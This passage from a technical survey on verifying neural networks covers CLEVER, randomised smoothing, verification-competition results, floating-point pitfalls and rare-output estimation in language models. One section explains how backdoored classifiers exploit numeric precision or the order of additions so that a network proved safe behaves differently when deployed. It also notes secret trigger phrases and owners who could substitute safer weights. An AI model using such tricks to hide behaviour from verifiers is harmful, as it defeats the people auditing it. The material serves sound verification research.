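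CLEVER samples batches of points in this ball, computes the gradient at each point, and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and takes the fitted upper limit as its estimate of L. In extreme value theory, this distribution describes the maxima of quantities that have a finite upper limit.

Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each input up to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary network. The resulting function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. But the output can still change when an input crosses from one level to the next.

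A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, so it is outside CLEVER's scope. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The function is then Lipschitz continuous, but if the ramps are narrow enough, a finite sample will almost certainly miss them all. This is an example of gradient masking, where a network's gradients make it seem less sensitive than it is. Rounding can have the same effect when a sigmoid unit's slope is so small that the computer stores it as zero, and CLEVER does not flag this.

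*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can run the rounding step normally but treat its slope as 1 when computing gradients. The paper adds that CLEVER uses the scores before the final softmax, which avoids one source of vanishing gradients, and that its random samples are likely to escape small flat regions.

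They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer classifier, with and without two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. For the class with the second-highest score, the average estimated safe distance was 0.142 without preprocessing. It fell to 0.102 when they reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3, and to 0.115 with JPEG compression. Without preprocessing, a gradient attack found harmful changes at an average distance of 0.206, which is larger than the estimated safe distance, so the estimates were at least plausible.

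The reply answers the objection for masking that the designer knows about, but not for an unknown steep region that no sample reaches. The corrected estimate also does not bound the complete system, which includes a rounding step. With 3-bit colour values, a change of one level out of 255 can cross a threshold and change the rounded value by 32 levels. Treating the slope of the rounding step as 1 ignores this jump.

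### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a worst-case guarantee from queries by changing the classifier. It takes any base classifier and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often to these noisy copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that its answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

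R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is also valid.

To see why, suppose we move the input by a distance r. Among all base classifiers with the same p_A, the top class loses the most probability when the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the move. Its probability is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

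We estimate p_A from samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual settings as 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. The method abstains if the lower bound on p_A is one half or less. In the best case, the network assigns every copy the same class, and the zero-failure bound gives p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9. Ten times as many samples would raise it only to about 2.2.

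The 99.9% confidence refers to the random noise. If the estimate of p_A is correct, the certificate covers every input within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker. However, it applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose a base classifier labels x "high" if g(x) is above 1 and "low" otherwise. It labels x = 0.501, the tip of the spike, "high". With σ = 0.1, only about 0.6% of noisy copies of this input land where g exceeds 1, so the smoothed classifier labels it "low", and the formula certifies that label for every input within 0.25. The certificate is correct, but it does not bound g.

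High dimensions limit the method because the certified region is a Euclidean ball. If every one of d inputs can change by ε, the total Euclidean change can reach ε√d. A radius of 1.9 therefore covers the following changes, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Image | Inputs | Largest change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.034, or about 9 levels out of 255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.005, or just over 1 level |

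More noise would increase the radius only if the base classifier still recognised the images. The 2019 paper also proves that the ball is the largest region anyone can certify from the class probabilities alone, so a better calculation cannot remove this limit. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes a series of negative results for smoothing and describes attempts to improve the method by reducing the input dimension before adding noise, or by varying the noise between directions.

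Networks with many outputs pose a separate problem. Hashemi and colleagues point out that a segmentation network needs a certificate for every pixel, and the probabilities of error can add up. For a 512 × 512 image, keeping the total below 0.1% requires an error probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per pixel. Where all 100,000 noisy copies agree, this stricter limit reduces the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.55σ. Pixels with a close vote need several times as many samples, or the method must abstain on them.

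## Competition results and wrong answers

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, so the results allow black-box search and architecture-based analysis to be compared on the same networks. The organisers also record wrong answers, which both kinds of tool have given.

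### How a tool earns points

Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related questions form a benchmark. A tool can report that the property holds, report a violation with a counterexample, or give no verdict. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no verdict scores zero. The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark, count a negative total as zero, and scale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 questions therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

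The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so "holds" counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool can therefore earn points without proving anything. If q is the chance that another tool refutes a guess of "holds", the guess earns on average

10(1 − q) − 150q,

which is positive when q is below 1/16. The penalty deters guessing only where some other tool is likely to find the violation.

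### The 2026 ranking

Thirteen tools from eleven teams entered in 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions, and Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Score | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
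| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

"Correct" here means that the answer earned points. The last column includes "violated" answers with a missing or invalid counterexample.

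α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the questions. Vibecheck came a close second without a single wrong answer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it combines many of the techniques from earlier sections, including zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming.

Seven of the 24 benchmarks came from the α,β-CROWN team, so small differences between the top-ranked tools may not mean much. SobolBox, the only black-box tool, entered none of those seven.

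On safenlp, a benchmark of small text classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones. The penalties for the wrong answers made its total negative, so it received no score. Without those penalties, it would have narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place. Agate's result is largely due to one late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples, which made them invalid.

### SobolBox against α,β-CROWN

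SobolBox, which samples the input box evenly and refines the most extreme outputs, also entered in 2025. It came last of seven tools with 593.3 points, against 1566.9 for α,β-CROWN, but it entered only nine of the 16 regular benchmarks. On those nine, α,β-CROWN scored the full 100 each time, for a total of 900, and found 803 of its 1,082 counterexamples, against 317 for SobolBox.

The results that Kaulen and colleagues give for these benchmarks are:

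| Benchmark | Free inputs | SobolBox: holds | SobolBox: violated | SobolBox: wrong | α,β-CROWN: holds | α,β-CROWN: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tllverifybench | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 118 | 43 | 1 | 139 | 47 |
| cgan | 5 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| safenlp | 30 | 795 | 215 | 21 | 433 | 647 |
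| sat-relu | 2–100 | 0 | 10 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| nn4sys | 1–308 | 107 | 0 | 0 | 194 | 0 |
| collins-rul | 400–800 | 19 | 15 | 0 | 39 | 23 |

SobolBox matched α,β-CROWN on tllverifybench and linearizenn, which have two and four inputs. A black-box search should do well with so few inputs. Some of the tllverifybench networks have tens of millions of parameters, and nnenum, which analyses them exactly with star sets, settled only 18 of the 32 questions. Tllverifybench also suits sampling because its creator chose the thresholds with the help of random outputs from each network, so if a network can cross a threshold, ordinary samples often cross it too.

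SobolBox earned most of its 593.3 points from "holds" answers, which are not proofs. Its counterexamples alone would have earned about 220 points.

On safenlp, some of the unproved answers were clearly wrong. Each question is whether a classifier gives the same class to every input in a box that represents rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions and earned points for 647 violations, while SobolBox earned points for 795 "holds" answers. These total 1,442, which is 362 more than the number of questions, so the two tools gave opposite answers and both earned points on at least 362 questions.

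The contradiction comes from how the organisers checked counterexamples. In their main ranking, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when they reran the network. Many of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples evidently fell just short of this. They still earned points, but they did not count against tools that had answered "holds". When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, SobolBox's credited "holds" answers on safenlp fell from 795 to 413, and its points on that benchmark fell from 6,950 to −54,170. Its wrong answers over the whole regular track rose from 55 to 437. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule. A few of the disputed properties may hold by less than a millionth, but sampling cannot determine whether they do.

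### A more cautious SobolBox

By 2026, SobolBox was giving far fewer "holds" answers. It earned points for 204, down from 1,122, and gave none on safenlp. Its score there dropped from 64.4 to 18.8, but it had only two wrong answers in the whole track, both on cgan. The 300-point penalty for them outweighed the 190 points it had earned on that benchmark for 19 credited answers. One of those 19 is doubtful, because SobolBox got credit for nine "holds" answers on cgan and no other tool established more than eight.

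SobolBox's search for counterexamples had meanwhile improved. On the benchmarks it entered, excluding safenlp, SobolBox found 152 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 165. On sat-relu, where SobolBox switches to a search over binary inputs, its count rose from 10 to 49 out of a possible 50.

SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered as a deliberately minimal baseline, makes it possible to separate the value of gradients from the value of layer rules. It looks for counterexamples only with a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN's bounds and never branches. The counterexamples found in 2026 include:

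| Benchmark | SobolBox, outputs only | SuperSimple, gradients | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 38 | 47 |
| sat-relu | 49 | 34 | 50 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| dist-shift | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| safenlp | 203 | 662 | 662 |

On safenlp, where all 30 inputs vary, the gradient attack found every violation that α,β-CROWN found, while SobolBox found fewer than a third as many. On the first three benchmarks, SobolBox did slightly better than the gradient attack. So the lack of gradients explains much of why SobolBox found fewer counterexamples, and layer rules matter more for showing that a property holds.

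Architecture-based methods also save time. On the first 45 ACAS Xu questions, where the property always held, α,β-CROWN usually took about 2 seconds to prove this. SobolBox, a black-box tool, usually took about 66 seconds to report the same result, although it didn't have to prove it.

### Unproved answers from other tools

Unproved "holds" answers can also come from methods other than black-box search. In 2025, NNV took first place on cifar100, a benchmark of image classifiers, by answering "holds" to 190 of the 200 questions. These answers probably came from its conformal prediction mode, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 questions, so at least 19 of NNV's answers contradicted a counterexample. With the tolerance, exactly 19 counted as wrong, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. Because scores on each benchmark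 are scaled to the best tool's, NNV's first place had also lowered α,β-CROWN's score by about 32 points.

Something similar may have happened in 2026 on a benchmark of small vision transformers. ACT, an architecture-based tool that came tenth overall, answered "holds" to all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123 and PyRAT for 70. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the benchmark's creators had already removed most questions that have counterexamples by running a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts on each. They warn that the remaining questions may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have unusually good bounds for transformers or a bug, and it would score 100 in either case.

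### Benchmarks with known answers

SoundnessBench was designed for this problem. It uses networks like the ones that Zhou and colleagues trained, in which the planted counterexamples are hard for a standard gradient attack to find. All 50 questions in the 2025 competition version had a counterexample, so any answer of "holds" was wrong:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Wrong "holds" answers | Score, exact check | Points, with tolerance |
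|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 84 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 36 | −2,700 |

NeuralSAT and CORA are both architecture-based, and their methods are sound in theory. The benchmark's creators regard such wrong answers as a likely sign of a bug. The 30 wrong answers still earned points under the exact check, although everyone could have known in advance that they were wrong. Kaulen and colleagues proposed using known answers as the ground truth in future, and the 2026 report still lists this as an idea to explore.

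The 2026 version had 60 questions, and some of its properties appear to hold, since five tools each reported exactly 14 "holds" answers. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple's gradient attack found none, which suggests the counterexamples were hidden as intended. NeuralSAT had eight wrong answers. α,β-CROWN had one, its only error of the year, and the penalty put it behind Vibecheck on this benchmark. SobolBox did not enter SoundnessBench in either year, so there is no result for a black-box tool on hidden counterexamples of this kind.

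The sat-relu benchmark also has known answers, because Edoardo Manino, who proposed it, generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. He then encoded each one as a ReLU network, much as in the proof that finding output ranges is NP-hard. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 questions correctly. This suggests that their basic logic is sound, but the networks have one hidden layer and look nothing like trained classifiers, so bugs in other layer types would not show up.

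### When two machines disagree

A counterexample can fail when it is rerun even if there is no bug. Kaulen and colleagues found cases where the same input gave slightly different outputs on different hardware because of rounding, so an input that broke the property on the verifier's machine sometimes satisfied it on the organisers' machine. They had not seen this in earlier competitions and had no agreed way to handle it, so they reported results both with and without a tolerance.

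A tolerance can make a true property count as violated. For example, the spike network g always stays below 2.5010005, since its maximum is 2.501. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, its output at x = 0.501 counts as a violation because it is within 10⁻⁶ of the bound. A verifier that proves the property and a search that "refutes" it would then both be right, because the verifier checks the exact bound and the search applies the tolerance.

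A tolerance on the inputs can change the result much more. If x must lie between 0 and 0.5, the maximum of g is 0.5. An input only 10⁻⁶ above the upper limit gives about 0.502, because the network is so steep there. The output is then off by about 2,000 times the tolerance.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore stopped accepting inputs outside the allowed set, however slightly. They ran every counterexample with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor and sorted the valid inputs by output:

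- If the output breaks the property exactly, the answer earns points and refutes any tool that answered "holds".
- If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the answer earns full points but refutes nobody.

Opposite answers can still both earn points under the second rule, but only in borderline cases. The organisers call the rule a compromise. Using the same software each time makes the organisers' verdicts repeatable, although another machine could give a different result for an input very close to the boundary.

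### Bounds on the wrong function

Verifiers also round numbers when they calculate bounds. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up keeps the exact result inside the interval. PyRAT's developers claim this protection only for calculations on an ordinary processor, while most leading tools rely on graphics processors for speed.

Szász and colleagues show that careful rounding is still not enough to bound the deployed program's output. Their simplest example is a sum of constants. In double precision, calculating (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 involves no rounding, so interval arithmetic returns exactly 1. A program that adds the same numbers in the order (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ returns 0, because double precision cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. The verifier's interval correctly bounds the exact sum but excludes the program's output.

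The interval does cover the program's output if the verifier uses the same number format and an order of additions that gives the most extreme result. That order is hard to find. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units and may combine the parts differently on each run, so one input can have several possible outputs. Szász and colleagues define the deployed network's output as the set of all results that have a positive probability, and say a verifier should bound the whole set. They know of no method that does this for hardware whose order of operations varies. Calculating the bounds with unlimited precision would not help, since they would still describe the exact function.

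An attacker can make the discrepancy between the exact function and the program as large as they like. Suppose someone adds this term to g:

5[1 − ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴)].

In exact arithmetic the bracket is zero, so the network still computes g and a verifier can prove that its maximum is 2.501. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the bracket is 1 and the program's outputs run from 5 to about 7.5, all above the proved maximum. In the backdoored classifiers that Szász and colleagues built, the precision or the order of additions likewise triggers the hidden behaviour, whatever the input.

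This attack differs from earlier ones on verifiers. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that rounding errors inside a mixed-integer solver can make a supposedly complete verifier return a wrong answer, but that problem is in the verifier and more careful arithmetic fixes it. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of digits after the point, might close the gap between the exact function and the program. Its rounding errors have a known limit, so a verifier could add them to its bounds. This would require changing how the network runs as well as how the verifier works.

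### Proofs that another program can check

The obvious way to guard against bugs and rounding errors in a verifier is to require evidence for "holds" answers as well as "violated" ones. The evidence for "violated" is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. "Holds" needs a proof, which takes more work to check, but a separate program can do this without repeating the search that produced it.

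For branch and bound, such a proof could record the tree of cases and, for each final case, a short calculation that rules out a violation. Suppose the property is that g never reaches 3. In the case where x runs from −1 to 0.5, the spike is off, and the triangles give

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/3 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − 2x)/3.

The two right-hand sides add up to (2 − x)/3. Since x is at least −1, this is at most 1, so g cannot reach 3 here. The checker only has to confirm these few lines with exact fractions, confirm that the triangles are valid for the interval, do the same for the other cases, and confirm that the cases cover every allowed input. It does not depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the inequalities, so a bug in that code cannot produce a false proof that passes. The checker is also much smaller than the verifier, which makes it easier to get right.

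The drawback is that every closed case needs its own calculation, so the proof could be enormous on the hardest questions, where α,β-CROWN works through millions of cases. Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for producing proofs in 2022, and the NeuralSAT team has since developed its own. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition required proofs, so a "holds" answer in the tables above is only as reliable as the tool that gave it. Ladner and colleagues describe proofs for every "holds" answer as a longer-term goal.

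A checked proof would have caught the wrong "holds" answers on SoundnessBench. It would not catch the term added to g, because the proof that the maximum is 2.501 is correct for the exact function. A single query would expose the term, since every input gives an output of at least 5 in single precision. But the query has to be run with the deployed program on the deployed hardware, because the same query in double precision would return an ordinary value of g.

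## Large models and withheld weights

Most networks in the verification competition are small compared with modern language models. On language models that large, verifiers run out of memory or give bounds too loose to use. Searches can still query these models but seldom find the rarest outputs. Owners of large models also often keep the weights private, so outsiders can only query the models unless the owner cooperates.

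### Size and free inputs

Whether a verifier can answer a question depends on more than the network's parameter count. The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. In the VGG-16 questions, the number of pixels allowed to vary ranged from one to the whole image. When only one pixel varies, the inputs to most neurons change little, so most ReLUs stay on or stay off and the verifier can represent them exactly. Many more ReLUs could be either on or off when every pixel varies.

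Transformers are harder to analyse than their size suggests because the rules for bounding attention's products and softmax give loose bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that both benchmarks were still in use in 2026. Even α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 transformer questions unproved.

Long inputs add to the computation. A transformer has a separate set of neuron values for every position in a text, and a verifier that substitutes backwards from one whole layer to an earlier one may need a coefficient for every pair of neurons between the two layers. With 4,096 neurons at each of 1,000 positions, that is about 1.7 × 10¹³ coefficients. A verifier could process them in batches, but its bounds would still loosen at every attention layer.

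### The slope of attention

A Lipschitz search needs no layer rules once it has a valid constant K, but standard dot-product attention has no K that holds for all inputs. Attention replaces the vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between the vectors.

A case with three tokens, each a single number, shows the problem. Let the tokens be t, R and −R, and let the score between two tokens be their product. The new value of the first token is

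y(t) = (t·e^(t²) + R·e^(Rt) − R·e^(−Rt)) / (e^(t²) + e^(Rt) + e^(−Rt)).

At t = 0 the three weights are equal and y is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 100, moving t from 0 to 0.01 raises y from 0 to about 58. R can be arbitrarily large, so no single K bounds the slope. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this holds in the general case for the same reason. When one token is zero, part of the slope grows with the variance of the others.

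If every token's vector has length at most R, a valid constant does exist. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that for a fixed R this constant grows at most roughly as fast as the square root of the number of tokens, and that the slope grows like R² for some arrangements of tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs come from a finite set, so they are always bounded.

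A search over a transformer's actual inputs can therefore assume that some K exists, but K may be too large to help. If each of 20 attention layers had a constant of 67, the product of those constants would exceed 10³⁶.

### Stating a property of a language model

Limiting how much each pixel of an image can change defines a box of inputs. Text has no equally natural version of this. A box around a token's vector consists almost entirely of vectors that correspond to no token, so a proof over the box has to cover inputs that cannot occur. The number of real prompts is finite, but a model with 48,262 possible tokens has more than 10¹⁴⁰ prompts of 30 tokens.

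The output property is harder still to specify, since no simple formula in the model's scores expresses "never writes buggy code". *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests asking a second model whether the code contains bugs and defining failure by its final answer. This makes the property precise, but a verifier would then have to analyse both models, and the second model could be wrong about the code.

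Generating a text also takes many runs of the network, because each new token is added to the input for the next run. The competition's original format for properties could not describe several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, can. Properties that involve several runs are still just as hard to verify.

Much of the work on language models therefore estimates how often an unwanted output occurs for a given distribution of prompts, instead of trying to prove that it never does.

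### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton tested several methods of estimating how often a small transformer would give a particular token the highest score. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight random distributions of prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. To obtain reference values, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

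With that budget, plain sampling would produce a token of probability 10⁻⁵ in about half of all attempts, and a token of probability 10⁻⁹ in about one attempt in 15,000. Even the reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, because these appear only about four times in 2³² runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then reweights the results to correct for this. For example, to estimate how often the spike network g exceeds 1 when x is uniform between −1 and 1, we could draw x only from the interval between 0.5 and 0.502. About 75% of these samples give an output above 1. The interval has a thousandth of the original probability, so the estimate is 0.075%, which is correct. But if g had a second spike elsewhere, the estimate would be too low, and we couldn't tell from the samples.

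Wu and Hilton use gradients to find suitable prompts. Their simpler method, ITGIS, treats each position separately and raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's score. Their other method, MHIS, changes one token at a time in a random walk, much like simulated annealing at a fixed temperature, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

A third method, QLD, reads the model's internal activations just before the final scores. It splits each activation vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

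For a true probability p and an estimate q, the researchers measured the error as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite score, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the reference values. On this measure, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and all three beat a constant guess, which stood in for plain sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones.

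Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the reference values in a real application. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They added a method, GA-AMLS, which starts from activations drawn from a fitted distribution. It keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, moves the copies at random and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹.

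| Method | What it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | Gradients and outputs | Estimates often fall to zero for the rarest tokens |
| QLD | Final activations | Estimates are too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
| GA-AMLS | Final activations | Errors vary more from token to token |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it mostly overestimates. GA-AMLS also depends on its fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates on the hexadecimal prompts to a poor fit.

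All these tests concern a single token and a model that always chooses the highest-scoring token. Deployed models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a fixed prompt can occasionally produce a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often this happens by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, then reweighting the sampled answers to correct for the change. This method estimated sycophancy and hallucination rates at least as accurately as plain sampling at every sample size.

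A stronger push produces more harmful answers but moves the altered model further from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which alters the weights instead, explains that if the altered model rarely gives a harmful answer that the original gives more often, the correction for that answer becomes very large and the estimate becomes unstable. Both methods require the ability to change the model's internals.

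### Forecasting from sampled queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that needs only the model's outputs or their probabilities. For each query in a small test set, the method measures the probability that the model's response shows an unwanted behaviour. It then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

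The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. The method assumes that for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.8:

| Number of queries | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% | forecast |
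| 100,000 | 5.12 | 0.6% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability that a Claude model would give a specific harmful answer to any of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked how to make dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the values.

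The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. The test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution, which poorly describes an attacker who adapts to the model. The forecast also assumes that the highest probabilities continue to rise smoothly. If a model misbehaved only after one secret phrase, ordinary queries would not reveal it, just as queries outside the spike in g do not reveal the spike.

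### Averages calculated from the weights

Importance sampling requires finding inputs that produce the rare output, which can be much harder than estimating that output's probability. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability.

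Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, which has since tried to outperform sampling by analysing the weights. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the whole event would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million. The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent, which requires looking inside the network.

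*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that achieves such a saving on fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Each neuron in the first layer receives an input z that is normally distributed, because it is a weighted sum of normal variables. If z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within about 0.001 by sampling would take roughly 340,000 runs.

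After the first ReLU the values are no longer normal, and neurons that share inputs are correlated. The algorithm therefore also tracks covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from normal. It updates these numbers layer by layer without running the network on any input.

For a fixed depth, the best version reaches a small error ε in a network of width n in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². At width 256, it was about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

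The advantage was greatest for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶ with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for hardware. Training is a bigger obstacle, since complicated dependencies that the algorithm does not track can become important in trained networks.

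Depth remains a problem even with random weights. The organisation ran a public contest in which entrants received the weights and could use any method, including sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like their own more competitive.

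The researchers had also conjectured that a method based on structure could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. In December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues) reported a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model had found. The weaker conjecture, that such a method can always at least match sampling, is still open.

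Even an accurate estimate of the average output is not an outer bound on the output. The spike in g raises the average only from 0.5 to 0.501 but raises the maximum from 1 to 2.501.

### Verification without revealing the weights

A model's owner may be willing to have it checked but not to hand over the weights. Secure two-party computation lets the model's owner and the test data's owner calculate bounds together while keeping their inputs private from each other.

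A common technique is to split each number into two random-looking shares. To share the weight 5 in arithmetic modulo 100, the model's owner could keep 62 and send 43 to the other party. The shares add up to 105, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 100, but neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. The two parties can add shared numbers by each adding the shares they hold. To multiply shared numbers, they have to exchange messages.

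CROWN's linear bounds suit this approach because they consist mostly of additions and multiplications. However, its rule for a ReLU depends on the signs of l and u, which neither party can see, so the parties cannot use them to choose between cases. They can replace these choices with arithmetic, for example by including both possible lines in the calculation and multiplying each by a hidden factor that is 1 for the correct line and 0 for the other. Researchers built a protocol of this kind that gave the same results as an ordinary calculation and took 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the model and the connection.

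The protocol has the same loose bounds as the method it runs, so it does not make larger models verifiable. Its security also assumes that both parties follow the rules, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages. A dishonest owner could enter the weights of a safer model than the one in use.

Ruling this out requires evidence that the weights in the calculation are the ones that answer users' queries. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights. The topics included zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, then use these proofs to show that both the verified model and the deployed one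 match it.

### What a proof about a surrogate is worth

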